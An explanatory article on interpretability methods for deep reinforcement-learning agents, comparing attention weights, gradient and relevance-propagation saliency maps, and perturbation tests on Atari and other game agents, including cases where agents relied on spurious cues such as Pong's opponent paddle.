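# How researchers find out what reinforcement-learning agents attend to

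## Agents, observations and the meanings of attention

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often from raw images. Such networks play many video games at or above human level, but their scores do not show which parts of the image they rely on. For example, an agent that wins by tracking the ball can get the same score as one that wins by copying its opponent's movements.

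Researchers who want to tell such agents apart ask what an agent "attends to". The phrase has three meanings, and some of the disagreement over the methods comes from confusing them.

### What a Pong agent receives and returns

The Atari 2600 game Pong is simple enough to illustrate all the parts. Two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth. The agent moves one paddle, and the game's built-in program moves the other. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the agent gets a reward of +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent has six actions, which are three motions (up, down, stay), each with or without the button that starts play.

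The observation is what the network receives at one moment. Many Atari agents follow the recipe in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which shrinks the 210 by 160 colour screen to a grey picture 84 pixels square and stacks the last four pictures, giving an input of 28,224 brightness values. Stacking helps because a single picture shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes it as one common remedy. The other is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from step to step. The choice matters for attention because a stack shows the ball in up to four places and the agent may rely on an old one, while an agent with a recurrent network may rely on something that has already left the picture.

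Preprocessing also limits what an agent could attend to. Mnih and colleagues cropped the screen to roughly the playing area. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracked five objects in its Pong agents' input: the ball, the two paddles, and the two scores shown as digits at the top.

The policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action, often by giving each action a probability. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of total future reward that gives later rewards less weight. In three of their four algorithms, Beylier and colleagues multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each decision of delay, so a point a hundred decisions away counts for about 37% of a point now.

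An agent's policy and value estimate can depend on different parts of the same image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) mapped the regions that influenced each and found that the most influential ones were very different. A claim about what an agent attends to should therefore specify which output it concerns. It should also specify the point in training. Training runs for millions of steps, and researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way.

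### Learning from recent play and from stored play

Four algorithms recur in this research. Two of them, A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), learn from recent play. An A2C agent plays a short stretch under its current policy, usually in many copies of the game at once. It compares the rewards that followed each action with its own value estimate, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, and discards the data. PPO works similarly but trains on each batch several times and limits how far the action probabilities can move in one round.

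DQN (deep Q-network) and QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN) learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. DQN's network estimates a value for each action. The agent has no separate policy network, and mostly takes the action with the highest value but occasionally a random one. The algorithm stores every step in the buffer, draws old steps at random, and moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames, while Beylier and colleagues set the buffer size to 100,000. QR-DQN estimates the spread of possible returns for each action, rather than only the average as DQN does.

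Under all four algorithms, the agent generates its own training data, so the data change when its policy changes. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently estimates that moving left is best. Its samples come mostly from the left-hand side, and if its estimate changes to favour moving right, the samples shift to the right too. A replay buffer smooths the training data by mixing play from many past policies, but the agent's current games still change with its policy.

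In Pong the change is large. An agent early in training misses most balls, so it mostly sees short rallies that end behind its own paddle. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that after a few million training steps a DQN agent perfects a "kill shot" into the upper or lower part of the court, which the built-in opponent cannot return. From then on, its games presumably consist in large part of preparing and playing that shot. An agent's state distribution is how often it encounters each state of the game under a given policy. This distribution shifts during training, which can mislead anyone who measures attention over time. Average attention over the agent's latest games can change because the network now responds differently to the same picture or because it is receiving different pictures.

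### Three questions in one phrase

In the narrowest sense, what an agent attends to is given by its network's attention weights. Some networks contain a layer that computes a weight for each region of the image, which sets how much that region contributes to the next layer. These weights are easy to read off, since the network computes them anyway. But they describe only one step of the computation, later layers may amplify or discard what passes through, and researchers dispute how much the weights explain. Many agents have no attention weights, so the question can't be answered for them in this sense. Beylier and colleagues, for example, gave all four algorithms in their study the usual Atari network, which has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output.

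Sensitivity is a broader notion that covers any input that would change the output if it were different. A saliency map gives a sensitivity score to every input feature, which in Pong means every pixel of every stacked frame. Researchers compute the map separately from the network's normal operation. Some methods work backwards from the output to the pixels, and others alter part of the picture and record how the output changes. Each map applies to one state, so researchers average over many states to describe the agent in general. The states they choose form the probe dataset, which they can either make once or collect again from each agent's play.

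It can be easy to read too much into a map even when the method works as intended. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and left out the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this one opponent. That may be right, but their network was recurrent and their method blurred only the newest frame, so the same map would also fit an agent that already had the ball's course in memory.

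In the third sense of attention, an agent attends to the features it needs in order to play as it does. To identify them, researchers have to change the environment, let the agent play on and see whether it acts differently. The result of this behavioural test always depends on the change made, so hiding the ball, recolouring it and moving it are different tests.

### A score that gives the ball away

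The three answers can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose someone modifies Pong so that the ball stays in the upper half of the court when the agent's score is even and in the lower half when it is odd. The score shown at the top of the screen now correlates with the ball's position. An agent with an attention layer trains on this version until it wins every match, and an investigator then takes three measurements.

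- The attention weights put 80% on the region around the ball and 5% on the digit. By this measure the agent attends to the ball.
- A saliency map for the choice between up and down gives the ball and the digit about equal scores. Little information from the digit passes the attention layer, but later layers multiply it by large numbers. By this measure the agent attends to both.
- The investigator then makes the display show the wrong digit while the game runs on as before. The paddle goes to the half that the digit indicates, and the agent misses. By this measure its play depends on the score.

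All of these results are correct. The investigator computed the map on ordinary states, where the ball and the digit agree, while the behavioural test created states where they disagree. Another agent with the same weights and the same map might have followed the ball when the digit was wrong, and only the behavioural test can distinguish the two agents.

Ordinary Pong contains a real cue of this kind, the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple comparisons. They noticed that a Pong agent was comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, and the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated. The team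 then tested ordinary image-based agents, trained with PPO, with the opponent invisible but still playing. Their scores fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents' scores dropped similarly.

Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play Pong. Delfosse and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the faithfulness of such maps, or how well they reflect what the output depends on. A milder reading is that the maps did show the opponent's paddle, but human viewers assumed it was there for a harmless reason. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, arguing that maps help to identify the decisive regions but do not explain the reasoning.

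Hiding the opponent also produces an image that never appeared in the network's training, and this alone could disrupt its play. A second variation partly addresses this concern by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it whenever the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues report that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. The 2021 paper *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* had already suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball is.

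### Reliance on features that happen to go with reward

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named the general problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent relies on features of the observation that correlate with reward during training but do not affect how the environment works. A displayed timer is a clear example, while the opponent in Pong is a borderline case because its position affects the rally.

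Their example comes from the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents were rewarded for progress to the right. Saliency maps highlighted the score and timer display in the corner, along with clouds and other background objects, all of which change as the character advances. Song and colleagues then trained an agent on the display alone, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When they instead blacked out the display during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Both gains exceed the standard deviation of 40 between runs, but they are modest, so the display can account for only part of the agents' difficulty with new levels.

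A linear model from the same work shows why a training score cannot expose this. Let the observation contain the true state twice, once in an encoding that every level shares and once in an encoding peculiar to the level. A policy can compute the best action from either copy. It can also take a share α of its decision from the common copy and 1 − α from the peculiar one, and since both copies yield the same best action, the mixture does too:

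α × (best action) + (1 − α) × (best action) = best action.

On a single training level, every value of α earns the same reward. On a new level, the peculiar encoding changes and the second term becomes noise, so only the policy with α = 1 is safe. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the peculiar encoding.

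Watching the agent play does not reliably help either. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict the expert's moves. Control networks were given random hints. All the networks reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not distinguish the two groups by their play. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 48% chose the agent that used the hints and 35% chose the control. When saliency maps were added, 26% chose the agent that used the hints and 58% chose the control.

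Asking what agents attend to is useful in practice because agents with equal scores can have different weaknesses. In the Breakout experiments of Beylier and colleagues, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN agents ended at around 400 points. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected, while the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training. DQN agents, which had scored only about 200 before the change, failed in the same way. Changes to the score display and to the colour of the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four types of agent.

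## Evidence from gradients and relevance propagation

Backward methods start from one number that the network has computed, such as the score of an action, and work back through the layers to the pixels. They need the network's weights and a single observation, but not a running game. Gradient methods measure how steeply the number changes with each pixel. Relevance propagation divides the number among the pixels. The two approaches can disagree even for a single neuron.

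### The slope at each pixel

The gradient map that researchers later applied to agents comes from work on image classifiers by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a linear score, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Here the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x⁰ a linear function approximates it:

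S(x) ≈ S(x⁰) + Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x⁰.

The saliency of pixel i is the absolute value of the slope gᵢ. Backpropagation, which also computes the updates in training, calculates all the slopes in one backward pass. For an Atari agent, this produces a separate map for each stacked frame, including the older frames that Greydanus and colleagues left unblurred.

These slopes do tend to be large on objects. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, although their network had learned only from image labels. Their method had a localization error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from locations. That is impressive for a by-product of classification, but it shows how well the bright pixels coincide with the object a person would name, not what the network's output depends on.

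Each slope describes how the output responds to a slight change in one pixel, but questions about agents usually concern whole objects. Suppose the ball in Pong moves by one pixel, so that its old place darkens by d and its new place brightens by d. The linear approximation predicts that the output changes by d × (g_new − g_old), where g_new and g_old are the slopes at the two places. If both slopes are 0.3, the predicted effect of moving the ball is zero. If they are 0.3 and −0.3, the predicted effect is 0.6d in size. A map of absolute values is equally bright at both places in either case, so it can't distinguish the two.

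One reason to drop the sign is that in photographs it mostly reflects the lighting. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes, while a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. They also note that signs are informative when the object always has the same colour, as with white handwritten digits. Atari balls and paddles are more like the digits, so signed maps are worth keeping for them.

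A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can entirely miss the effect of removing an object. Suppose an output rises with the strength x of some feature and levels off at 1, so that S = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but deleting the feature takes the output from 1 to 0. Smilkov and colleagues describe this problem as saturation. Redundant cues also produce it. If S = min(a + b, 1) and a = b = 1, both gradients are zero, and the output falls only if both cues disappear. The ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong are so closely correlated that an agent could easily have learned to use them as redundant cues. Methods that alter the image can test removal directly, but they would have to remove both cues at once to detect the effect.

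### Noisy copies and coarse grids

Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate at a scale too fine to mean anything. They followed the slopes of one pixel along a short path from a photograph to a copy that people could not tell from the original. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the slopes changed considerably. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the map M over n copies of the image with random noise added:

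M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad produced the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image brought little visible improvement. Beylier and colleagues used SmoothGrad to check their results on agents, with 20 copies and σ = 0.1.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the SmoothGrad maps by eye. They concede that the speckle may accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing hides it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that many pixels in SmoothGrad's noisy copies fall outside the valid brightness range, and puts the noise this adds to the maps at up to 12.62%. A completely black pixel falls outside the range in half of the copies. Frames from games with black backgrounds consist mostly of such pixels, so the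 problem may be worse there than in photographs.

Processing for display can greatly change how the map looks. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, so the map can come out almost black if the values aren't capped, for example at the 99th percentile. Some methods also multiply each slope by the pixel's brightness. This gives sharper pictures, but part of the sharpness comes from the image itself, and a pixel with value zero always scores zero, however large its slope.

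Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by working on a late layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) calls the result a coarse localization map, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the steps. The method computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to each channel of the last convolutional layer, averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel, sums the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive values. The coarseness is a serious limitation for Atari agents. The usual network reduces an 84-by-84-pixel picture to a 7-by-7 grid at that layer, so each cell covers about 12 pixels in each direction. The ball in Pong is only a pixel or two wide, and an agent has to know its vertical position more precisely than a 12-pixel cell can show.

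### Dividing the output among the inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach, which aims to break the output down into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns the output's value to the output neuron as its relevance and passes it back one layer at a time:

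Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ measures how much neuron i in the earlier layer contributed to neuron j. For each j the fractions add up to one, so the relevances in every layer sum to the same total, which is the output. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the layer-wise conservation principle.

The rules differ in how they define q. The alpha-beta rule separates positive from negative contributions. With zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, the input times its weight, it reads

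Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ,

where the plus and minus signs select the positive and negative parts and α − β = 1 keeps the total constant.

A neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1 and 1 outputs 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

| Input | Weight | Input × weight | Gradient | LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | LRP, α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
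| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive contributions, 1 and 3, count, so the first input receives a quarter of the output and the third receives three quarters. The second input receives nothing, although setting it to zero would raise the output from 3 to 4, and it matters as much as the third when measured by the gradient. It still affects the map indirectly. If it grew from 1 to 3, the output would fall to 1 and the relevance of the other two inputs would shrink from 0.75 and 2.25 to 0.25 and 0.75, but the map would not show that the second input was the cause.

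Setting α = 2 and β = 1 restores the negative evidence but exaggerates it, giving a relevance of −3 to an input that subtracted 1. A third option, the epsilon rule, divides the output in proportion to the signed contributions and adds a constant ε to the absolute value of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied it with ε = 1 in the last layer of a classifier for tissue images. In the example above, ε = 1 gives relevances of 0.75, −0.75 and 2.25, which add up to 2.25 instead of 3, so a quarter of the relevance is lost.

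Beylier and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0 for their Atari and Pong agents, on the grounds that pixel values and the activations in these networks are never negative. This choice has a drawback for agents in particular, because much of what matters in a game is a reason not to do something. Suppose a hidden unit in a Ms. Pac-Man agent responds to a ghost on the left and lowers the score for moving left. In the map for "left", this unit gets no relevance and passes none on, so the ghost may be missing from that map even though it makes moving left dangerous.

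LRP also depends on what an output of zero means. A value estimate in Pong is negative when the agent expects to lose more points than it wins. If two contributions of 1 and −3 produce an output of −2, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns the whole −2 to the input that pushed the estimate up. Beylier and colleagues faced a related question with simulated arms, where each output makes a muscle tense, relax or stay as it is. They sensibly chose zero to mean "stay as it is", but an output of exactly zero then leaves no relevance to distribute, however much information went into the decision to hold still.

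In the first layer they used another rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixels' brightness. Black pixels can therefore receive relevance, and some of it spreads from an object to its surroundings. Even so, LRP maps of their custom Pong agents put a larger share of their total on the game's objects than did maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method, all of which put more than 60% on the background.

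Beylier and colleagues count this in favour of LRP. It does make the maps easier to read, but an empty patch of court can matter to an agent because the output would change if the ball appeared there. A gradient reflects that possibility, whereas LRP divides the output for the current image among its pixels. A high share on the background of a gradient map may therefore be noise, or it may correctly show that changes there would affect the output.

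### Which output to explain

With an image classifier, researchers usually explain the score of the winning class. With an agent, they can explain the action it took, an action it rejected, its value estimate or a single unit inside the network, and each choice will produce a different map.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provided the early example. The value Q that DQN estimates for an action a in a state s has two parts:

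Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a).

Wang and colleagues built a network that computes V and A in separate streams, and made gradient maps for both. V is how good the situation is, and A, the advantage, is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual choice. In the driving game Enduro, the map for V highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The map for A showed very little when no car was in front, since steering then made hardly any difference. When a car was directly ahead, the map for A highlighted it.

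An ordinary DQN has no separate streams for state value and action advantage, so a map of its Q-value mixes the two. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that an agent trained with a DQN variant had an average state value of about 15, while the values of its best and second-best actions differed by only about 0.04. The relevance totals in LRP maps for those two actions would differ by less than 0.3%. Such a map can accurately show why the agent expects a high score but show almost nothing about why it chose a particular action.

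Subtracting one action's Q value from another's cancels V, which is the same for every action. The gradient of that difference shows what would tip the choice from one action to the other. Researchers can also explain how each action's Q value deviates from the average over all actions. The network of Wang and colleagues effectively does this by subtracting the mean advantage before adding the streams together.

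Policy networks raise a similar issue. They compute a raw score z for each action and convert the scores into probabilities π that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores when they generated images typical of a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. For an agent this comparison with the alternatives may be exactly what one wants. The gradient of the log-probability is

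∇ log π(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ_b π(b) ∇z(b),

that is, the slope of the chosen action's score minus the average slope of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. Anything that raises all the scores equally drops out. The drawback is that the map fades as the agent becomes more certain. With two actions and a probability of 0.99 for the chosen one, the formula gives 1% of the difference between their slopes; at a probability of 0.5 it gives 50%.

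LRP can also start from a hidden layer. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) first ran LRP from the output of A2C agents to the last hidden layer and kept the units that together held 90% of the relevance. They then ran it from each of these units to the pixels. This separates units that respond to the ball from units that respond to a paddle, which a single map would merge.

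The later study by Beylier and colleagues kept the two passes for LRP, but its gradient and SmoothGrad versions differentiate the hidden layer directly. As the formulas are written, a unit contributes to these gradient maps even if it has little effect on the output. In the A2C and PPO agents, the policy and the value estimate share this layer, so the maps are not specific to either one. The LRP and gradient methods therefore measure slightly different things, though agreement between them is still informative.

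### From example frames to measured masks

For years, researchers mostly used backward maps by looking at a few frames and judging whether the highlights made sense. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) mapped the value and policy gradients of agents in a shooting task and a task of gathering medical kits. The highlights lay around the monster in the shooting task and near the kits in the gathering task, and the paper concludes that the network had learned to attend to reasonable regions. Such a judgement guarantees little. The maps of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents looked equally reasonable, but the agents' play depended on the opponent's paddle.

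*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used LRP heatmaps to infer agents' strategies. In Breakout, a skilled player digs a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and destroys many of them. Early in the game, relevance lay almost entirely on the ball. Later it also covered the tunnel area, and diffuse relevance remained above the bricks. The paper takes this as clear evidence of the agent's strategy. In Video Pinball, relevance lay on the ball and on the trigger for a bonus life.

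The heatmap cannot establish that the agent was aiming for the tunnel, though it may well have been. The agent was a DQN, so its output includes the value of the situation, and a nearly finished tunnel is likely to lead to many points whether or not the agent is steering the ball towards it. The same heatmap would be consistent with an agent that digs tunnels by accident and has learned that they lead to points. Saying that the agent has a strategy implies something about what it would do in other situations, for example if the tunnel were on the other side, and a heatmap of one state does not show that.

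Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, used a numerical measure instead of judging by eye. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, and varied the image size from 48×48 to 112×112 pixels without changing how much of the scene was visible. They compared two networks, Impala and Impoola, which have identical convolutional layers. Impala passes every position of the final feature map to the next layer, so its number of weights grows steeply with resolution. Impoola first averages each channel over all positions, which keeps the number of weights constant. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, Impoola's best average on unseen levels was 0.674, at 112×112 pixels, and Impala's was 0.527, at 80×80 pixels.

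To find out why, Trumpp and colleagues examined Starpilot, in which the agent must track small, fast projectiles and enemies. For every frame from five episodes, they computed the gradients of the value estimate and of the action's log-probability. They took the absolute values, capped them at the 99th percentile and scaled them to between 0 and 1. Pixels above 0.1 counted as attended, which gave a value mask and a policy mask for each frame. A mask's sparsity is the share of pixels below that threshold. The sparsity of Impoola's policy masks rose from about 0.72 at a resolution of 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112 pixels, and in example frames the attended pixels were concentrated around the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. Impala's policy masks remained diffuse, with roughly constant sparsity on unseen levels. The value masks of both networks covered large parts of the scene at every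 resolution.

The comparison between the networks is the strongest part of this evidence because it suggests that sharper pictures alone don't explain the sparser masks. Impala received pictures of the same resolution, and its masks did not change in the same way. Sharper pictures could make masks sparser because a projectile smaller than a pixel still fills a whole pixel, which is a larger share of a low-resolution picture. The contrast between policy and value also fits what Wang and colleagues saw in Enduro a decade earlier with a different algorithm.

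The masks do not support much more than that. Sparsity measures how concentrated the slopes are, not where they are, so scattered pixels can score the same as a tight cluster around an enemy. It is also a proportion, so the marked pixels could fall from 28% to 18% of the picture even as their number roughly doubled, from about 1,150 to 2,260. And because each frame has its own scale, a frame in which nothing could sway the policy can produce as full a mask as one in which a single projectile determines its choice. This procedure would have erased the near-empty advantage map on Enduro's open road, probably the most informative picture in the work of Wang and colleagues.

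The networks' gradients may also differ for a reason unrelated to enemies or projectiles. Impoola's averaging sends the same gradient back to every position within a channel, while Impala has separate weights for each position. This difference in how the networks compute makes their sparsity figures harder to compare.

Trumpp and colleagues cautiously suggest that more localized attention explains the better scores. In Starpilot, Impoola's scores did rise as its attention became more localized. Repeating the measurement on Coinrun, one of the games where extra resolution brought little improvement, would help test this explanation. If Impoola's masks became just as sparse there, localized attention would be unlikely to explain the gains in other games.

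## Evidence from altering the input

The most direct way to test whether an output depends on the ball is to remove the ball from the image and run the network again. Perturbation methods do this to each part of the observation in turn. They can work without access to the network's weights, and they can detect large effects that gradients miss when an output has levelled off. The hard part is choosing what to replace the ball with, because the network always needs a complete image.

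### Blurring one patch at a time

The simplest replacement is a grey square, but it brings in a new colour and new edges, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead, which mostly removes detail. Their procedure for a frame I has four steps:

1. Blur a copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 3 pixels. Call this copy A.
2. Choose a point and build a mask M with values between 0 and 1, highest at the point and fading around it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
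3. Blend the two pictures pixel by pixel: I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A. The result is blurred near the point and unchanged far from it.
4. Give the network I′ in place of the newest frame, leave the earlier frames as they were, and take half the squared change in the output.

With z for the raw action scores and V for the value estimate, the last step gives

S_policy = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)² and S_value = ½ (V − V′)².

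Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down an 80-by-80 picture, for a total of 256 positions, and enlarged the result into a map. They used raw scores because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. As a result, the map also includes changes that make no difference to the policy. If a blur raises all six of a Pong agent's raw scores by 1, S_policy is 3, although every action is as likely as before.

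The researchers interpret the blur as making the agent less certain where an object is. For very small objects, blurring is closer to deleting them: a single white pixel on a black background keeps less than 2% of its brightness at its original position. Blurring a large plain area, such as an empty stretch of court, changes nothing, so the area scores zero even if the agent relies on the ball not being there. A gradient map can give such an area a nonzero score.

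### Strong, overfitted and half-trained agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for 40 million frames with an algorithm closely related to A2C and watched saliency videos of the three that beat human scores. Before seeing the maps, they had thought that the Pong agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the court and then aimed high. They changed their minds after seeing the map described earlier, which highlighted the agent's paddle but not the approaching ball. After the winning shot, the highlight moved entirely to the ball.

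Another of their experiments gives some support to the other reading of that map, that the agent had the ball's path in memory. They shrank the values in the network's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

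In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of aliens, researchers could not tell by watching whether the agent aimed or just fired at dense clusters. The policy map highlighted one particular alien before the shot, and the value map highlighted it afterwards, shortly before the reward. In Breakout, the value map lit up at the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70 while the agent dug its tunnel. The Space Invaders case is stronger evidence of a plan because it involves the policy map as well as the value map.

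The agents trained with hint pixels are a better check because the right answer was known in advance. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the agents given useful hints from those given random ones. After seeing the maps, 68% of the surveyed students named the hint pixels as the main information the overfitted Breakout agent used. In some frames, though, the maps also highlighted the ball, and some students still chose it.

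Greydanus and colleagues compared checkpoints ten million frames apart to study learning. Early maps of the Breakout agent were diffuse. Later, the policy map settled on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the corner where the tunnel would go. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield above the ship. In Pong, the maps shifted slightly towards the ball. All the frames came from games played by fully trained agents, so the differences must come from the networks. However, the early agents may rarely have reached such positions in their own games.

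The maps were perhaps most useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents tracked the cleared corridors, apparently as a proxy for Pac-Man's position, and did not track the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received no direct penalty for being caught. An Enduro agent's map highlighted the distant mountains instead of the car it was about to hit. Each observation suggests a specific fix, such as adding a penalty for being caught, and trying the fix would test the diagnosis.

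### Removing whole objects

A blurred patch can cover parts of several objects or only the edge of one. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed one object at a time. They found the objects by sliding a small template image of each kind across the screen, painted one over with the background colour, and computed

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a).

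The companion paper *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same procedure. The sign of an object's score, w, shows whether the object raises or lowers the value of an action. If the value of moving left rises when a ghost disappears, the ghost gets a negative score and counts as a "bad" object for that move. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 could miss such a ghost.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether these maps help people understand a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Forty participants first judged whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time (guessing would give 50%), improving from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. They then predicted the agent's next move. The group that saw maps got 58.0% right and the group that saw ordinary screenshots got 56.5%, not a significant difference.

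This comparison is slightly biased against the maps, because they replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, and they did not show the walls or what each object was. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. But the screenshot group did significantly better in another trial. The study shows that people can connect the maps to the game, but not that they understand the agent.

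### Effects on the chosen move

The value of a move includes the value of the whole position, so removing an important piece can lower the value of every move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, trapping a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the values of all the moves so much that both earlier methods highlight it. The blur method's policy score also highlights a black pawn, although removing that pawn only makes a different bishop move more attractive.

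Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has two requirements. Specificity means that removing the feature must lower the chosen action's value relative to the others, and not merely shift all actions together. Relevance means that the removal should leave the other actions' standing among themselves largely alone. For specificity, SARFA converts the values into shares that add up to one,

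P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share. For relevance, it computes such shares for the other actions only, before and after the removal. It then measures how far the two sets differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are the same, and sets K = 1/(1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

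S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low. Suppose the chosen move has value 2 and two other moves each have value 1. The three examples below imitate removing the queen, removing a piece the tactic needs, and removing the pawn.

| Effect of removing the piece | New values (chosen, other, other) | Drop in chosen value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
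| All moves lose 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| One other move gains 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

SARFA scores the queen correctly but not the pawn. Removing the pawn leaves the chosen move's value unchanged, so object masking gives the pawn zero, but SARFA gives it 0.46. The chosen move's share drops because a rival move has become better, and K offsets only a small part of the drop. In this example at least, the relevance requirement is much weaker than the verbal description suggests.

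The scores also depend on the units of reward. Wang and colleagues found that the values of the two best actions in Seaquest differed by about 0.04. The formula would give those actions almost equal shares, even though the agent nearly always takes the better one, so a removal could reverse the agent's choice and still barely change Δp.

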